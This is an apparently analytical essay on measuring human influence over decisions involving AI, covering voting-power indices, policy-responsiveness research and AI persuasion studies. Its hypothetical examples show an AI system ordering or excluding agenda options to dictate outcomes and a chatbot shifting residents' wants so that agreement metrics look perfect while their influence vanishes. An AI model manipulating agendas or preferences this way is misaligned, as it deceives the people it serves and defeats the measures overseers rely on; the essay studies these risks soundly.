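An AI system that has no vote can still determine the result. Suppose three councillors can fund only one of a library, a road or a park. Ann ranks them library, road, park. Ben ranks them road, park, library, and Carla ranks them park, library, road. A majority prefers the library to the road, the road to the park, and the park to the library. Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that majority voting has a dictator, because majority preferences can form a cycle like this one.

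Suppose an AI system now chooses the order of the votes. If it puts the road against the park first, the road wins and then loses to the library. If it starts with the library against the road, the library wins and then loses to the park. If it starts with the park against the library, the park wins and then loses to the road. If the councillors vote according to their real preferences, the system can produce whichever result it is set up to produce. Each councillor still has a Banzhaf index of 0.5, and any two still form a decisive coalition in every vote.

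Leaving options out is simpler than ordering them and harder to notice. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people wouldn't know about the options that an AI system had excluded. Researchers who studied non-decisions faced the same difficulty.

The formal approach can capture some of this if the analyst includes the gatekeeping in the rule. Suppose a proposal becomes policy only if an AI system lists it and at least two of three councillors then vote for it. Every minimal winning coalition contains the system and two councillors. If the listing decision and each vote are independent and equally likely to go either way, the system's Banzhaf index is 0.5 and each councillor's falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But these figures only cover proposals that someone has put to the system. If the system also generates the proposals, the analyst has no complete list of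 options to use in the calculation.

Small effects on the agenda might also accumulate. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) includes a toy simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among several actions while an AI system suggests one and slightly changes its value. The AI system's effect was 1/200 the size of the random fluctuations in value, yet the simulated person became increasingly likely to choose a single action. The result depends on a small push being repeated in the same direction, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence of how common it is.

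### Rules and practice

In the town whose seven councillors approve an AI-drafted budget, these measures would assign all the influence to the councillors. Each councillor has a Banzhaf index of 0.3125, while the AI system has an index of zero because it has no vote. These figures would be the same whether the councillors had studied the draft or never opened it.

Governments sometimes reason in the same way. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises the US Department of Homeland Security for avoiding a high-risk classification for AI tools by arguing that a person reviews their output. She thinks this argument rests on a fallacy. Formally, the reviewer makes the decision, so a measure based on the rules would support the department's position.

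Defenders of the indices reply, fairly, that the indices were never meant to describe behaviour. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover distinguish *a priori* voting power, which comes from the rules, from actual voting power, which also depends on what the members want. Someone designing a constitution needs to measure *a priori* power, since the rules will outlast the current members. A right to reject the budget also matters to councillors who have never used it, because they could use it next year.

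Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, try to overcome this division. They define a person's *menu* as the set of outcomes the person could bring about by reporting different preferences, given what everyone else reports. When seven councillors approve a budget unanimously, each has a menu of one outcome, because the budget would pass without that councillor's vote. In a 4–3 vote, each member of the majority has a menu of two. The Banzhaf index is the share of all possible patterns of the others' votes that would give a person a menu of two, whereas the menu itself depends on the pattern that occurred. Calculating the menu therefore requires data on preferences as well as the rules.

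Even the formal rules are easy to get wrong. Banzhaf took the threshold for passing a measure in Nassau County to be 16 votes, but by a later account it was 19. At 19, the member with three votes has a Banzhaf index of 9/32, or about 0.28, instead of zero. An analyst studying a large company, with hundreds of partly automated approvals rather than the rules of one county board, should expect to make mistakes too.

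### Delegates that vote alike

The assumption that members vote independently is doubtful for people and more so for AI systems. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013), which discusses voters in general, says the assumption clearly fails in several practical contexts. Market concentration is a particular reason to doubt it for AI. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a few companies and models will probably dominate the market for AI agents, at least at first, so a few models may in effect make decisions that used to belong to millions of different people.

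In the committee of three people and two AI delegates, suppose the delegates are copies of one model and always vote the same way. The seats and the voting rule are unchanged, but the copies now act as one member with two votes. The pair is pivotal when one or two of the three people vote yes, which happens in 6 of 8 cases, so its joint power is 0.75. A person is pivotal only when the other two people both oppose the copies, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so each person's power falls from 0.375 to 0.25.

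Each person's power falls linearly as the delegates agree more often. If the delegates vote alike on a share *a* of proposals, and the votes are otherwise random, each person's power is 0.5 − 0.25*a*. Independent delegates agree half the time, which gives 0.375. Delegates who agree on 90% of proposals give 0.275, close to the 0.25 for perfect copies. An organisation that knows its rules but not *a* therefore can't calculate each person's power.

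*a* is easier to measure for software than for people, since an organisation can run both delegates on the same past proposals and count how often they agree. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) does something similar for groups of AI classifiers that vote on how to label data. It computes both indices exactly on each item in a test set, so the result depends on how the classifiers actually voted.

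The three people can still outvote the copies whenever they agree, so as a united group they lose no influence when the delegates turn out to be copies. They lose influence only as individuals, who sometimes disagree. Whether human influence in the committee has fallen therefore depends on whether it is measured for the group or for each person.

Human influence also depends on whom the AI delegates work for. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes AI proxies that could help people vote on far more ballot questions than they could study themselves. If a proxy's vote would change whenever its owner's wishes changed, the owner has influence through it, even though a count of the coalition's members would list the proxy as an AI system. The essay *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* welcomes such representatives but argues that people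 would also need institutions designed to preserve their agency, and that economic solutions of this kind ignore where people's preferences come from. Even if both points are right, a proxy can sometimes carry human influence. Before concluding that people have lost a seat to AI, an analyst should check whether the seat's vote responds to what some person wants.

### Decisions without a vote

Decisive coalitions can exist without a vote. If a hospital gives a drug only when a doctor orders it and a safety system raises no objection, the doctor and the system form a minimal decisive coalition. As Moon and Boudreaux claim, their metrics apply to a wide variety of processes, but only if an analyst can identify who takes part and which combinations of their choices produce each result.

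Much of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about has no decision rule. Rents, slang and the popularity of a musical genre result from millions of separate choices that no one adds up. The RAND report defines collective human agency as humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment, according to *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an opinion article in The Washington Stand. An analyst can write down the rules of most institutions, but most of the social environment has no such rules, so the metrics cover only part of what the definition includes.

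### Unequal stakes

Counting coalitions also leaves out how much a decision matters, and to whom. Suppose the mixed committee votes on whether each of its three human members may take a month's leave. Each person has a Banzhaf index of 0.375 in all three decisions. If each person instead decides on their own leave, they have an index of 1 in that decision and 0 in the other two, an average of 0.33. By this measure, people have more power when colleagues and AI delegates can refuse their leave than when they decide for themselves.

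Basteck and Lojkine distinguish *freedom*, a person's influence over outcomes that matter to that person, from *power over others*, their influence over outcomes that matter to other people. Letting people decide about their own leave raises each person's freedom from 0.375 to 1 and removes their power over one another, but an average that mixes the two hides this improvement. To apply the distinction, an analyst has to know which outcomes matter to whom, and no voting rule specifies that.

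### What an organisation would have to record

To compute the RAND metrics, an organisation would have to list its decisions and record who can propose, approve, block and reverse each one, what happens if nobody acts, and whether each participant is a person or an AI system. For the tests above, it would also have to record which model each AI participant uses, how often the participants vote alike, who compiles the options, which options they drop, and how much is at stake for whom. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human composition of decisive coalitions over time, so the organisation would also have to update these records as its software changes.

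Few organisations are likely to have all this, but some of it already exists in delegation schedules, software permissions and minutes. Voting records can be used to check the rest. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) measured members' power on the online voting platform of Germany's Pirate Party, using both the theoretical indices and the voting history itself. Where people review AI recommendations, override rates could provide a similar check.

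Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure. They suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat coalition composition as a measurable dimension of AI risk. The effect would depend on where the minimum is set. If every minimal coalition had to include at least one person, the committee with two AI copies would meet the requirement, even though each person on it has lost a third of their voting power. It would fail if people had to form a majority of every minimal coalition, but so would the committee with two independent delegates.

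Another recommendation is to assess whether an organisation could return to human decision-making if it had to, which requires people with the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The town could test this by having its staff prepare one budget without the AI system, since a list of coalitions would not show whether they still can.

In June 2026, Boudreaux said that RAND was developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Current evaluations mostly test what a model can do and whether it is safe. An agency audit would also have to test the model in specific decision-making settings, because the same model could be a harmless adviser to one committee and hold the deciding votes on another.

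## Does it show influence when outcomes match what people want?

Most of what a society does doesn't follow a voting rule, but people can still observe the results. An obvious test of human influence is to ask people what they want and compare that with what they get. Political scientists have done this since at least the early 1960s, mainly for legislatures, and it is now the most developed way of measuring influence from outcomes.

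The test comes in two versions. *Congruence* is how closely outcomes match people's preferences, whatever the reason for the match. *Responsiveness* is how much outcomes change when people's preferences change. Researchers usually estimate responsiveness by regression, which in its simplest form means fitting a straight line to data:

Policy = a + b × Preferences + error

The slope *b* is responsiveness. The intercept *a* is the level of policy the line predicts when preferences are at zero, and the error is the difference between actual policy and the line's prediction. If *b* is zero, policy is on average the same where people want more of something as where they want less. Nagel defines power as causal, so *b* measures influence only to the extent that the line describes cause and effect. Most disputes about responsiveness are about whether it does.

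### A good match without influence

Suppose three towns ask their residents each year how many hours a week the library should be open, and compare the answers with the actual hours over three years.

| Town | Hours residents want | Hours the library opens | Slope *b* | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 30, 40, 50 | 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 6.7 hours |
| Burley | 30, 40, 50 | 50, 60, 70 | 1 | 20 hours |
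| Corley | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 | Unknown | 0 hours |

If these slopes are causal, Burley's residents have the most influence and the worst match, perhaps because their council always adds 20 hours for students at a nearby college. Ashby's council ignores its residents but comes much closer to what they want. Corley has a perfect match, but nobody can tell whether its residents have any influence, because what they want has never changed.

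Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, gives an example in which responding to public opinion moves policy further from what people want. The minimum wage is $11, and citizens who used to want $10 now want $11. If the government responds to this change by adding a dollar, the wage will be a dollar higher than citizens want, whereas ignoring the change would give them exactly what they want.

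Matsusaka also checked whether the two measures correlate in practice. He needed cases where voters and legislators had voted on the same question, and found them in American states where citizens can force a referendum on a law the legislature has passed. His data cover 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 laws in 10 states. He counts a legislator's vote as congruent if it agrees with the majority in their district.

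Overall, 66% of the votes were congruent, compared with the 50% that random voting would produce. Matsusaka then calculated congruence and the slope separately for each law in each chamber, which gave 66 pairs of figures. The slope explained less than 1% of the variation in congruence. The steepest slope, 6.71, came from a 2015 vote in North Dakota's senate on corporate dairy and pig farms, in which only 35.6% of senators voted with their districts. A steep slope can occur with low congruence when senators from the districts most opposed to a law vote against it and most other senators vote for it, even though majorities in those senators' districts also oppose it.

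Congruence was 79.6% for laws that voters later approved and 48.8% for laws that they repealed. The slopes were 2.69 and 3.20 respectively, so someone judging by the slope would conclude that legislators represented their voters better on the repealed laws. The data are limited because the referendums came months after the legislators voted, so campaigns may have changed people's minds in between, and because laws that attract a referendum are more controversial than most.

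Matsusaka takes representation to mean voting as one's constituents would, so he counts these results against the slope and asks what else it could be for. It could be for measuring influence, and Burley shows that a measure of influence need not track congruence. Matsusaka's results are more worrying for anyone who hopes to monitor human influence by checking how often the majority gets its way, because the majority can often get its way with any amount of influence, including none.

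### Whose preferences does American policy follow?

The best-known use of these slopes is the political scientist Martin Gilens's research on American inequality. Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to federal policy. For each change, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether it took effect within four years. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) re-examines his data.

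At first, he found positive slopes for every group, from 0.31 for the low-income group to 0.49 for the affluent one. (The slopes relate the log odds of adoption to the log odds of support, so with a slope of 0.5, quadrupling the odds of support doubles the odds of adoption.) But the groups mostly wanted the same things. Support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with support among the low-income group and 0.94 with support among the middle group, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. If officials had listened only to the affluent, the other groups' slopes would still have been positive.

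Gilens addressed this by keeping only the questions on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. That left 723 questions for the low-income and affluent groups. The low-income slope fell to 0.02 on these questions, while the affluent slope was 0.46. He concluded that when the groups disagreed, policy was "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens."

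In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page put average citizens, affluent citizens and organized interest groups into a single model, using a different scale for the slopes. When the model included only average citizens, their slope was 0.64. When the other two groups were added, it fell to 0.03, while the slope for the affluent was 0.76. With the other actors held neutral, the estimated chance of a policy change was about 30% whether few or many average citizens wanted it. For the affluent, the chance rose from 18% when one in five were in favour to 45% when four in five were. Gilens and Page noted that ordinary people still often get what they want because they happen to agree with those who have influence, which they called "democracy by coincidence."

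The following year, Omar Bashir questioned whether the model could separate groups that agreed so often. He simulated data in which the true slope for average citizens was 0.41, and reported that the model still estimated a slope near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir's program had discarded about 95% of the simulated datasets before calculating that share, and that converting the simulated outcomes to yes or no had weakened the true slopes. Without those two steps, the share fell to 0.7%, which refutes the 20% figure.

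Bashir also found that, on the 185 questions where the middle and affluent groups leaned in opposite directions, the middle group got its preferred outcome 47% of the time. This figure measures congruence and doesn't show that the two groups had roughly equal influence. Only about a third of the 1,779 proposed changes took effect, and the middle group more often opposed the change, so it would have won many of these contests even if nobody had listened to it.

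Enns made a related argument in an earlier article, also from 2015. Suppose 52% of the middle group and 40% of the affluent want a higher minimum wage, while 72% and 60% want more money for schools. The groups are 12 points apart on both questions, which Gilens's analysis would count as disagreement, but both put schools first. A government that listened to either group would be more likely to fund schools than to raise the minimum wage. On the real questions with gaps of more than 10 points, the two groups' preferences still correlated at 0.68. Enns called the result coincidental representation and thought it might explain why middle-income voters had not revolted.

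Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, disagreed, arguing that policy didn't match middle-income people's preferences often enough to satisfy them. For measuring influence, how often the middle group agrees with the affluent matters less than what would happen if they stopped agreeing. If the affluent changed their minds about school funding and the middle group did not, a government that listened only to the affluent would change the funding, and the middle group would learn that it had never had any influence over it.

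### How selecting disagreements can mislead

In May 2026 Enns raised the more serious objection that selecting the questions on which groups disagree can produce Gilens's pattern even if both groups have the same influence. This can happen because of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling the parts of a dataset removes or reverses a trend that holds within each part. An example with just four made-up proposals shows the effect.

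| Proposal | Who likes it more | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Affluent | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| B | Affluent | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| C | Low-income | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| D | Low-income | 80% | 60% | 30% |

From A to B, support rises by 40 points in both groups and the chance of adoption rises by 20 points, so both groups have a slope of 0.5. The same is true from C to D. But a single line fitted to all four proposals has a slope of 0.8 for the affluent group and zero for the low-income group.

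This happens because A and B are much more likely to pass than C and D, and the affluent like them more. Average affluent support is 60% for A and B and 40% for C and D, which makes the pooled line for the affluent steeper. Average low-income support is 40% for A and B and 60% for C and D, which makes the low-income line flatter. Any analysis that keeps only large gaps tends to produce this imbalance. Low-income support can't be above 90% if the affluent have to like a proposal at least 10 points more, and it can't be below 10% if low-income people have to like it at least 10 points more.

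To see whether this could explain Gilens's result, Enns created 1,000 artificial datasets in which the low-income and affluent groups had the same effect on policy, a slope of 0.164 each. He copied the other relevant features from the real data, including the higher pass rate for proposals that the affluent liked more. When he applied Gilens's method to these datasets, the median estimates were −0.01 for the low-income group and 0.49 for the affluent, close to Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. Researchers should therefore expect Gilens's result even in a country where both groups have equal influence, unless the difference in pass rates is itself a form of influence.

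Enns then returned to the real data and added a variable that equals 1 for proposals that the affluent like more and 0 for the rest. This lets the two sets of proposals have different intercepts, like the two pairs in the table. The slopes became 0.33 for the low-income group and 0.31 for the affluent. When Enns instead matched the two sets so that they had the same spread of support, the slopes were 0.44 and 0.31.

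Research on women gives another reason to distrust the original method. Kopkin and Roberts used it in 2023 and found essentially no relationship between women's preferences and policy. Mathisen found a negative relationship in 2024. Both results are hard to believe, since women are more than half of the American population and are more likely to vote than men. Enns found the same imbalance in these data, and the results disappeared when he corrected for it.

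Enns shows that slopes of 0.33 and 0.31 do not prove equal influence. He simulated a country in which only the affluent affected policy, and after matching, the low-income slope was still 0.31. When he simulated a country in which only low-income people affected policy, the affluent slope was also 0.31. The groups' preferences are so similar, even on the questions where they differ most, that a group with no influence appears to have a lot.

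### One group at a time

Larry Bartels, another prominent researcher on unequal representation, argues that the slope from a model that includes only one group's preferences measures neither congruence nor influence. It can't measure congruence because it contains no information about the distance between what people want and what they get. It doesn't measure influence because the omitted group's preferences still affect the estimate for the included group, and this bias grows the more closely the groups agree. Keeping only questions on which the groups disagree reduces the bias but can't remove it, since low-income and affluent preferences still have a correlation of 0.60 on those questions. The objection applies equally to Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46 and to Enns's 0.33 and 0.31.

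Bartels has more confidence in models that include all the groups at once, such as the one by Gilens and Page. High correlation between the groups' preferences makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them. If two groups' preferences have a correlation of 0.94, a researcher needs about 8.6 times as many policies to get the same precision as with uncorrelated preferences, which is a reason to collect more data. Bartels also objects to colleagues who treat an imprecise result as evidence of equal influence, because a study can be too small to detect a real difference.

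The combined model's estimates are biased if the same flawed survey question distorts the figures for both groups. Gilens and Page corrected for this because they considered the uncorrected results implausible. Enns found that the results depend heavily on the size of the correction. Nobody knows the right size, but he thinks theirs was too large. So these data don't support either the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence or the claim that they have as much as the affluent.

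For collective human influence, it may matter less which income group policy follows. Enns's final analysis compares the public as a whole with interest groups, whose positions have little relation to public opinion. With every variable on a scale from 0 to 1, the slope was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance. This is some evidence that policy depends on what Americans want, but it can't show how many Americans have influence. The public's preferences have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the affluent, so the public's slope would look much the same if officials listened only to the affluent.

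### Is the intercept an advantage?

The variable Enns added to separate the two sets of proposals has a coefficient of 1.18 in the low-income model. Suppose half of low-income people favour a proposal. In the model, it has a 20% chance of adoption if they like it more than the affluent do, and a 45% chance if the affluent like it more. The odds of adoption are about 3.3 times as high in the second case, the same increase as if low-income support rose from 14% to 86%.

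In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?*, Gelman (2026) put to Enns the natural objection that this sounds close to what Gilens had been saying all along. Enns replied that if it is an advantage, it works by a different mechanism from responsiveness. He finds it absurd to suppose that legislators pass a proposal because the affluent like it more than other people do, regardless of how many affluent people like it, because legislators don't have such detailed information about opinion. If they did, he argues, they would presumably look for proposals with broad support.

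He also doubts that it is an advantage. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the low-income group favoured a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The model gives the cut a better chance of passing because more of the affluent favoured it, even though 83% of them didn't. Spending $600 billion of a budget surplus on Medicare had the support of 84% of the affluent, but the model gives it a lower chance because even more low-income people supported it.

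This reply is persuasive about the Medicare cut, but it doesn't show that the intercept is harmless. In the low-income model, some of the 1.18 coefficient could reflect affluent influence, because among proposals with equal low-income support, those that the affluent like more than low-income people do have more affluent support by definition. That can't explain the 0.69 coefficient in the affluent model. Among proposals with equal affluent support, those the affluent like more have *less* low-income support. If low-income people had any influence, these proposals should pass less often, yet they pass more often. Something other than the two groups' levels of support seems to make them more likely to pass.

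Robert Erikson suggested in 2015 that proposals favoured by low-income people may face a more difficult political environment, which Enns takes to include interest groups, the very rich and politicians' own views. The very rich plausibly contribute to this difficulty. If support for a proposal rises steadily with income, it will be even higher among billionaires, whose influence would show up in the intercept.

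Under the working definition, the intercept reflects affluent influence only if policy would have been different had the affluent wanted something else. Gilens's data can't show whether it would have been. But an index that reported only slopes could show equal responsiveness to two groups even if proposals that one group preferred always had two or three times the odds of passing.

### Other reasons for a slope

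A slope can be positive because officials already wanted what the public wanted. Elkjær found that Danish spending followed the preferences of richer citizens more closely than those of poorer ones. He thought this was because richer citizens understood economic conditions better and the government was reacting to the same conditions. Geography can have a similar effect. Gelman recalls that political differences between Republican and Democratic states were much more closely related to the views of upper-income voters than to those of lower-income voters. Politicians' positions would then be easier to predict from the views of richer voters, even if politicians gave those voters no special attention.

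The usual remedy is to add officials' own views to the model, when someone has measured them. Elkjær and Iversen studied 21 democracies and concluded that the middle class largely decides how much governments redistribute. Bartels reports that the middle class's apparent effect vanished when the model also included which parties had governed. But if voters choose a government because of its views, those views are one way voters have influence, and a model that holds them constant leaves that influence out.

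Causation can also run backwards, from policy to opinion. Brooks and Manza found that countries with more public support for the welfare state spend more on it, and inferred that opinion drives spending. It is at least as plausible that people who grow up with generous benefits come to approve of them. An outside event can also move policy and opinion together. A foreign threat, for example, may lead both citizens and generals to want a larger defence budget. Public support for defence spending and the spending itself would then rise together, even if public opinion had no effect on the generals.

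Finally, the people with the most influence may be missing from the data. Gilens and Page treated the 90th percentile as a proxy for the rich, but its household income in 2022 was about $155,400, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn between them. In his supplement, Enns used a survey of very wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 policy questions, their preferences had a correlation of 0.67 with the general public's. Since the affluent and middle groups have a correlation of 0.94, it is mathematically impossible for the affluent to resemble the very rich more than they resemble the middle. (The largest possible correlation between the affluent and the very rich is about 0.88.)

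This argument combines different surveys with different questions, so it is less conclusive than it sounds. Gilens and Page had some evidence against it. On 13 questions from 2011, the preferences of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, and at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. But even the top 2% is a much broader group than the donors and owners who might matter most. A study of AI and public policy could make the same mistake if it surveyed software engineers to find out what the owners of AI companies want.

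### Designs that could identify causes

Opinion surveys can't settle these questions, so Enns recommends other methods, including audit studies and field experiments. In an audit study, researchers send officials requests that are identical except for one detail, such as the sender's name, and compare the replies. Because the researchers assign the versions at random, a consistent difference in the replies must come from that detail. Enns cites Butler, who concluded from research that includes such studies that legislators do not discriminate by gender. But officials who reply politely to everyone could still vote on policy as a few donors wish.

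A field experiment could measure constituents' influence on legislators' votes. Researchers could survey every district before a vote and give a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Suppose that in districts where most people support the bill, 70% of the informed legislators vote for it and 55% of the others do. The 15-point difference is the effect of learning what constituents want. It would understate constituents' total influence, because some legislators in the other half would already have known their districts' views.

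Researchers can also estimate influence from sudden rule changes. For example, a state might give some of its towns the right to force a referendum on the budget. Suppose the slope between residents' preferences and spending then rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in those towns, and from 0.2 to 0.3 over the same period in similar towns without the right. The estimated effect of the right is the difference between the two increases, 0.2. This assumes that the slope would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is doubtful if the towns with the angriest residents got the right first.

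Bartels expects experiments to be of limited use in this field because political processes are so large and complex, and thinks researchers will mostly have to rely on imperfect observational data. That seems right for national legislatures, but less clearly so for decisions that officials have handed to software, since the people in charge can choose when and where to introduce it.

### Testing a system run by AI

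Suppose a county uses an AI system to draft the budgets of its 50 towns and wants to know whether residents still influence those budgets. What residents want has to vary across towns, or every town will be like Corley. It also has to vary independently of the other things that affect the budget. For example, the system may rely on a forecast of library visits, and residents may want longer library hours in the towns where the forecast is high. The slope would then be positive even if the system ignored what residents said. The forecast poses the same problem as the preferences of the affluent in Gilens's data. If its correlation with what residents want is 0.94, the county needs 8.6 times as many budget decisions to separate their effects as it would if the two were uncorrelated.

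Trial runs with altered surveys would create independent variation, but only for the step from reported wants to drafts. To test the whole process, the county could introduce the system in a randomly chosen half of the towns first and compare their slopes with those in the other half, as with the referendum right.

The county would also need records of what residents wanted and what the town spent, starting some years before the system arrived, and of what the system proposed once it was in use. It should ask residents what they want before they see the draft, because afterward they may endorse whatever they have just read. Asking early won't help, though, if the system has been influencing their wants all year. The county should also ask residents directly rather than rely on the system's estimate of what they want. If that estimate wrongly showed that residents cared only about roads, a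 proposal to spend only on roads would score very well against it.

Then the county would have to wait. Gilens allowed four years for each proposal, although most of the changes came within two. Bartels considers 15 to 33 annual observations too few to separate the influence of several groups on national spending. A single town with one budget a year could therefore wait decades, and the supplier would have replaced the AI system many times by then. Pooling 20 budget lines from each of the 50 towns would give 1,000 observations a year, but these would provide less evidence than 1,000 separate decisions, because a town that spends more on its library usually has to spend less on something else.

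## What if AI shapes what people want?

Comparing outcomes with what people want measures their influence only if neither the outcomes nor whoever decides them produced those wants. If an AI system shifts people's wants toward what it was already going to deliver, the measured agreement between wants and outcomes rises even though people have less influence. Lukes's third dimension of power describes the same problem among humans. With AI, the same software could draft a town's budget and answer residents' questions about it.

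### Two years in three towns

Suppose residents of three towns want their libraries to open for 30, 40 and 50 hours a week. In the first year, a finance officer sets each library's hours at 10 plus half of what its residents want. In the second year, an AI system takes over the budget and keeps the existing hours, whatever residents want. It also runs the towns' chatbot, which persuades residents before the annual survey that the existing hours are about right.

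| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours residents want | 30, 40, 50 | 25, 30, 35 |
| Hours the library opens | 25, 30, 35 | 25, 30, 35 |
| Average gap | 10 hours | 0 hours |
| Responsiveness slope | 0.5 | 1 |
| Extra hours if residents had wanted 10 more | 5 | 0 |

The libraries keep the same hours throughout. Congruence becomes perfect and the slope doubles, but residents lose all their influence. Even if the chatbot moved their wants only halfway, the average gap would fall to 5 hours and the slope would rise to 0.67.

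Trial runs with altered surveys would expose this system, because its drafts would stay the same. They wouldn't expose a system that shapes wants first and then follows them faithfully. Let w₀ be what residents would have wanted without the system, t the hours it steers them toward, and s the share of the distance it moves them. They end up wanting

w = (1 − s)w₀ + st

If the library then opens for exactly w hours, an altered survey would show a slope of 1, but the effect of w₀ on the hours is only 1 − s. If s is 0.9, residents who would have wanted 10 more hours get one more. In a simple case like this, a researcher can find the effect of original wants on outcomes by multiplying their effect on current wants by the effect of current wants on outcomes.

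People's wants can also change without persuasion. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when it adjusts to what is available. In Aesop's fable, for example, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, residents might stop wanting an evening bus because ten years of draft budgets have left it out. An AI system that controls the agenda could therefore raise measured agreement without arguing for anything.

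### Signs of distortion in ordinary use

In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, the first large-scale study of how conversations with an AI assistant might distort people's judgment. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences.

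Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure someone who knows the facts into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates the person's position, and the person might send it because they are short of time. A count of public comments would record the same support for the development in all three cases.

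The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts the severe rates at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

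These figures measure potential, not actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user valued beforehand. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who could disempower a patient by controlling prescriptions and explaining the illness. Whether that happens depends on how the doctor uses the position. Signs of actual distortion were rarer, at 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the conversation to complain. The classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is not a demanding test because there are only four levels.

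The user ratings are more troubling for preference-based measures. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, often including expressions of regret. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, so a measure based on satisfaction would count them as well served.

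### How far conversations move opinions

Experiments can show how a conversation with AI changes people's views, because researchers decide who has one. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 AI models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average persuasive conversation moved them 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. For the one model they followed up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

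The larger effect on opponents matters for the formula above. If AI moved everyone by the same 10 points, people would stay as far apart as before and s would be zero. Moving opponents further brings people closer together around the AI's position, so their original views count for less. (Part of the difference may arise because supporters have less room to move up the scale.)

Effects on voting were smaller. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Chatbots raised support for their assigned candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect lasted a month. Bailey and Torres (2025) report that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, roughly four times the average effect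 of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, and found that AI moved people 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

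An opinion survey could miss AI's effect on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

It is less clear how much of this happens outside experiments that pay people to argue about politics with an AI for ten minutes. In November 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that there was no evidence of it outside experiments. Later that month, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reported a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations,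 equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

This is good evidence against the fear that a slanted assistant would quietly change its users' views, at least on one policy over eight weeks. However, Kalla's comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, so the experiment couldn't detect any influence that both chatbots shared, and such influence is plausible. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six widely used models, none of them instructed to persuade. Their views shifted significantly more than those of a control group that chatted about travel, and the six models had very similar effects.

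### Four ways to correct the measure

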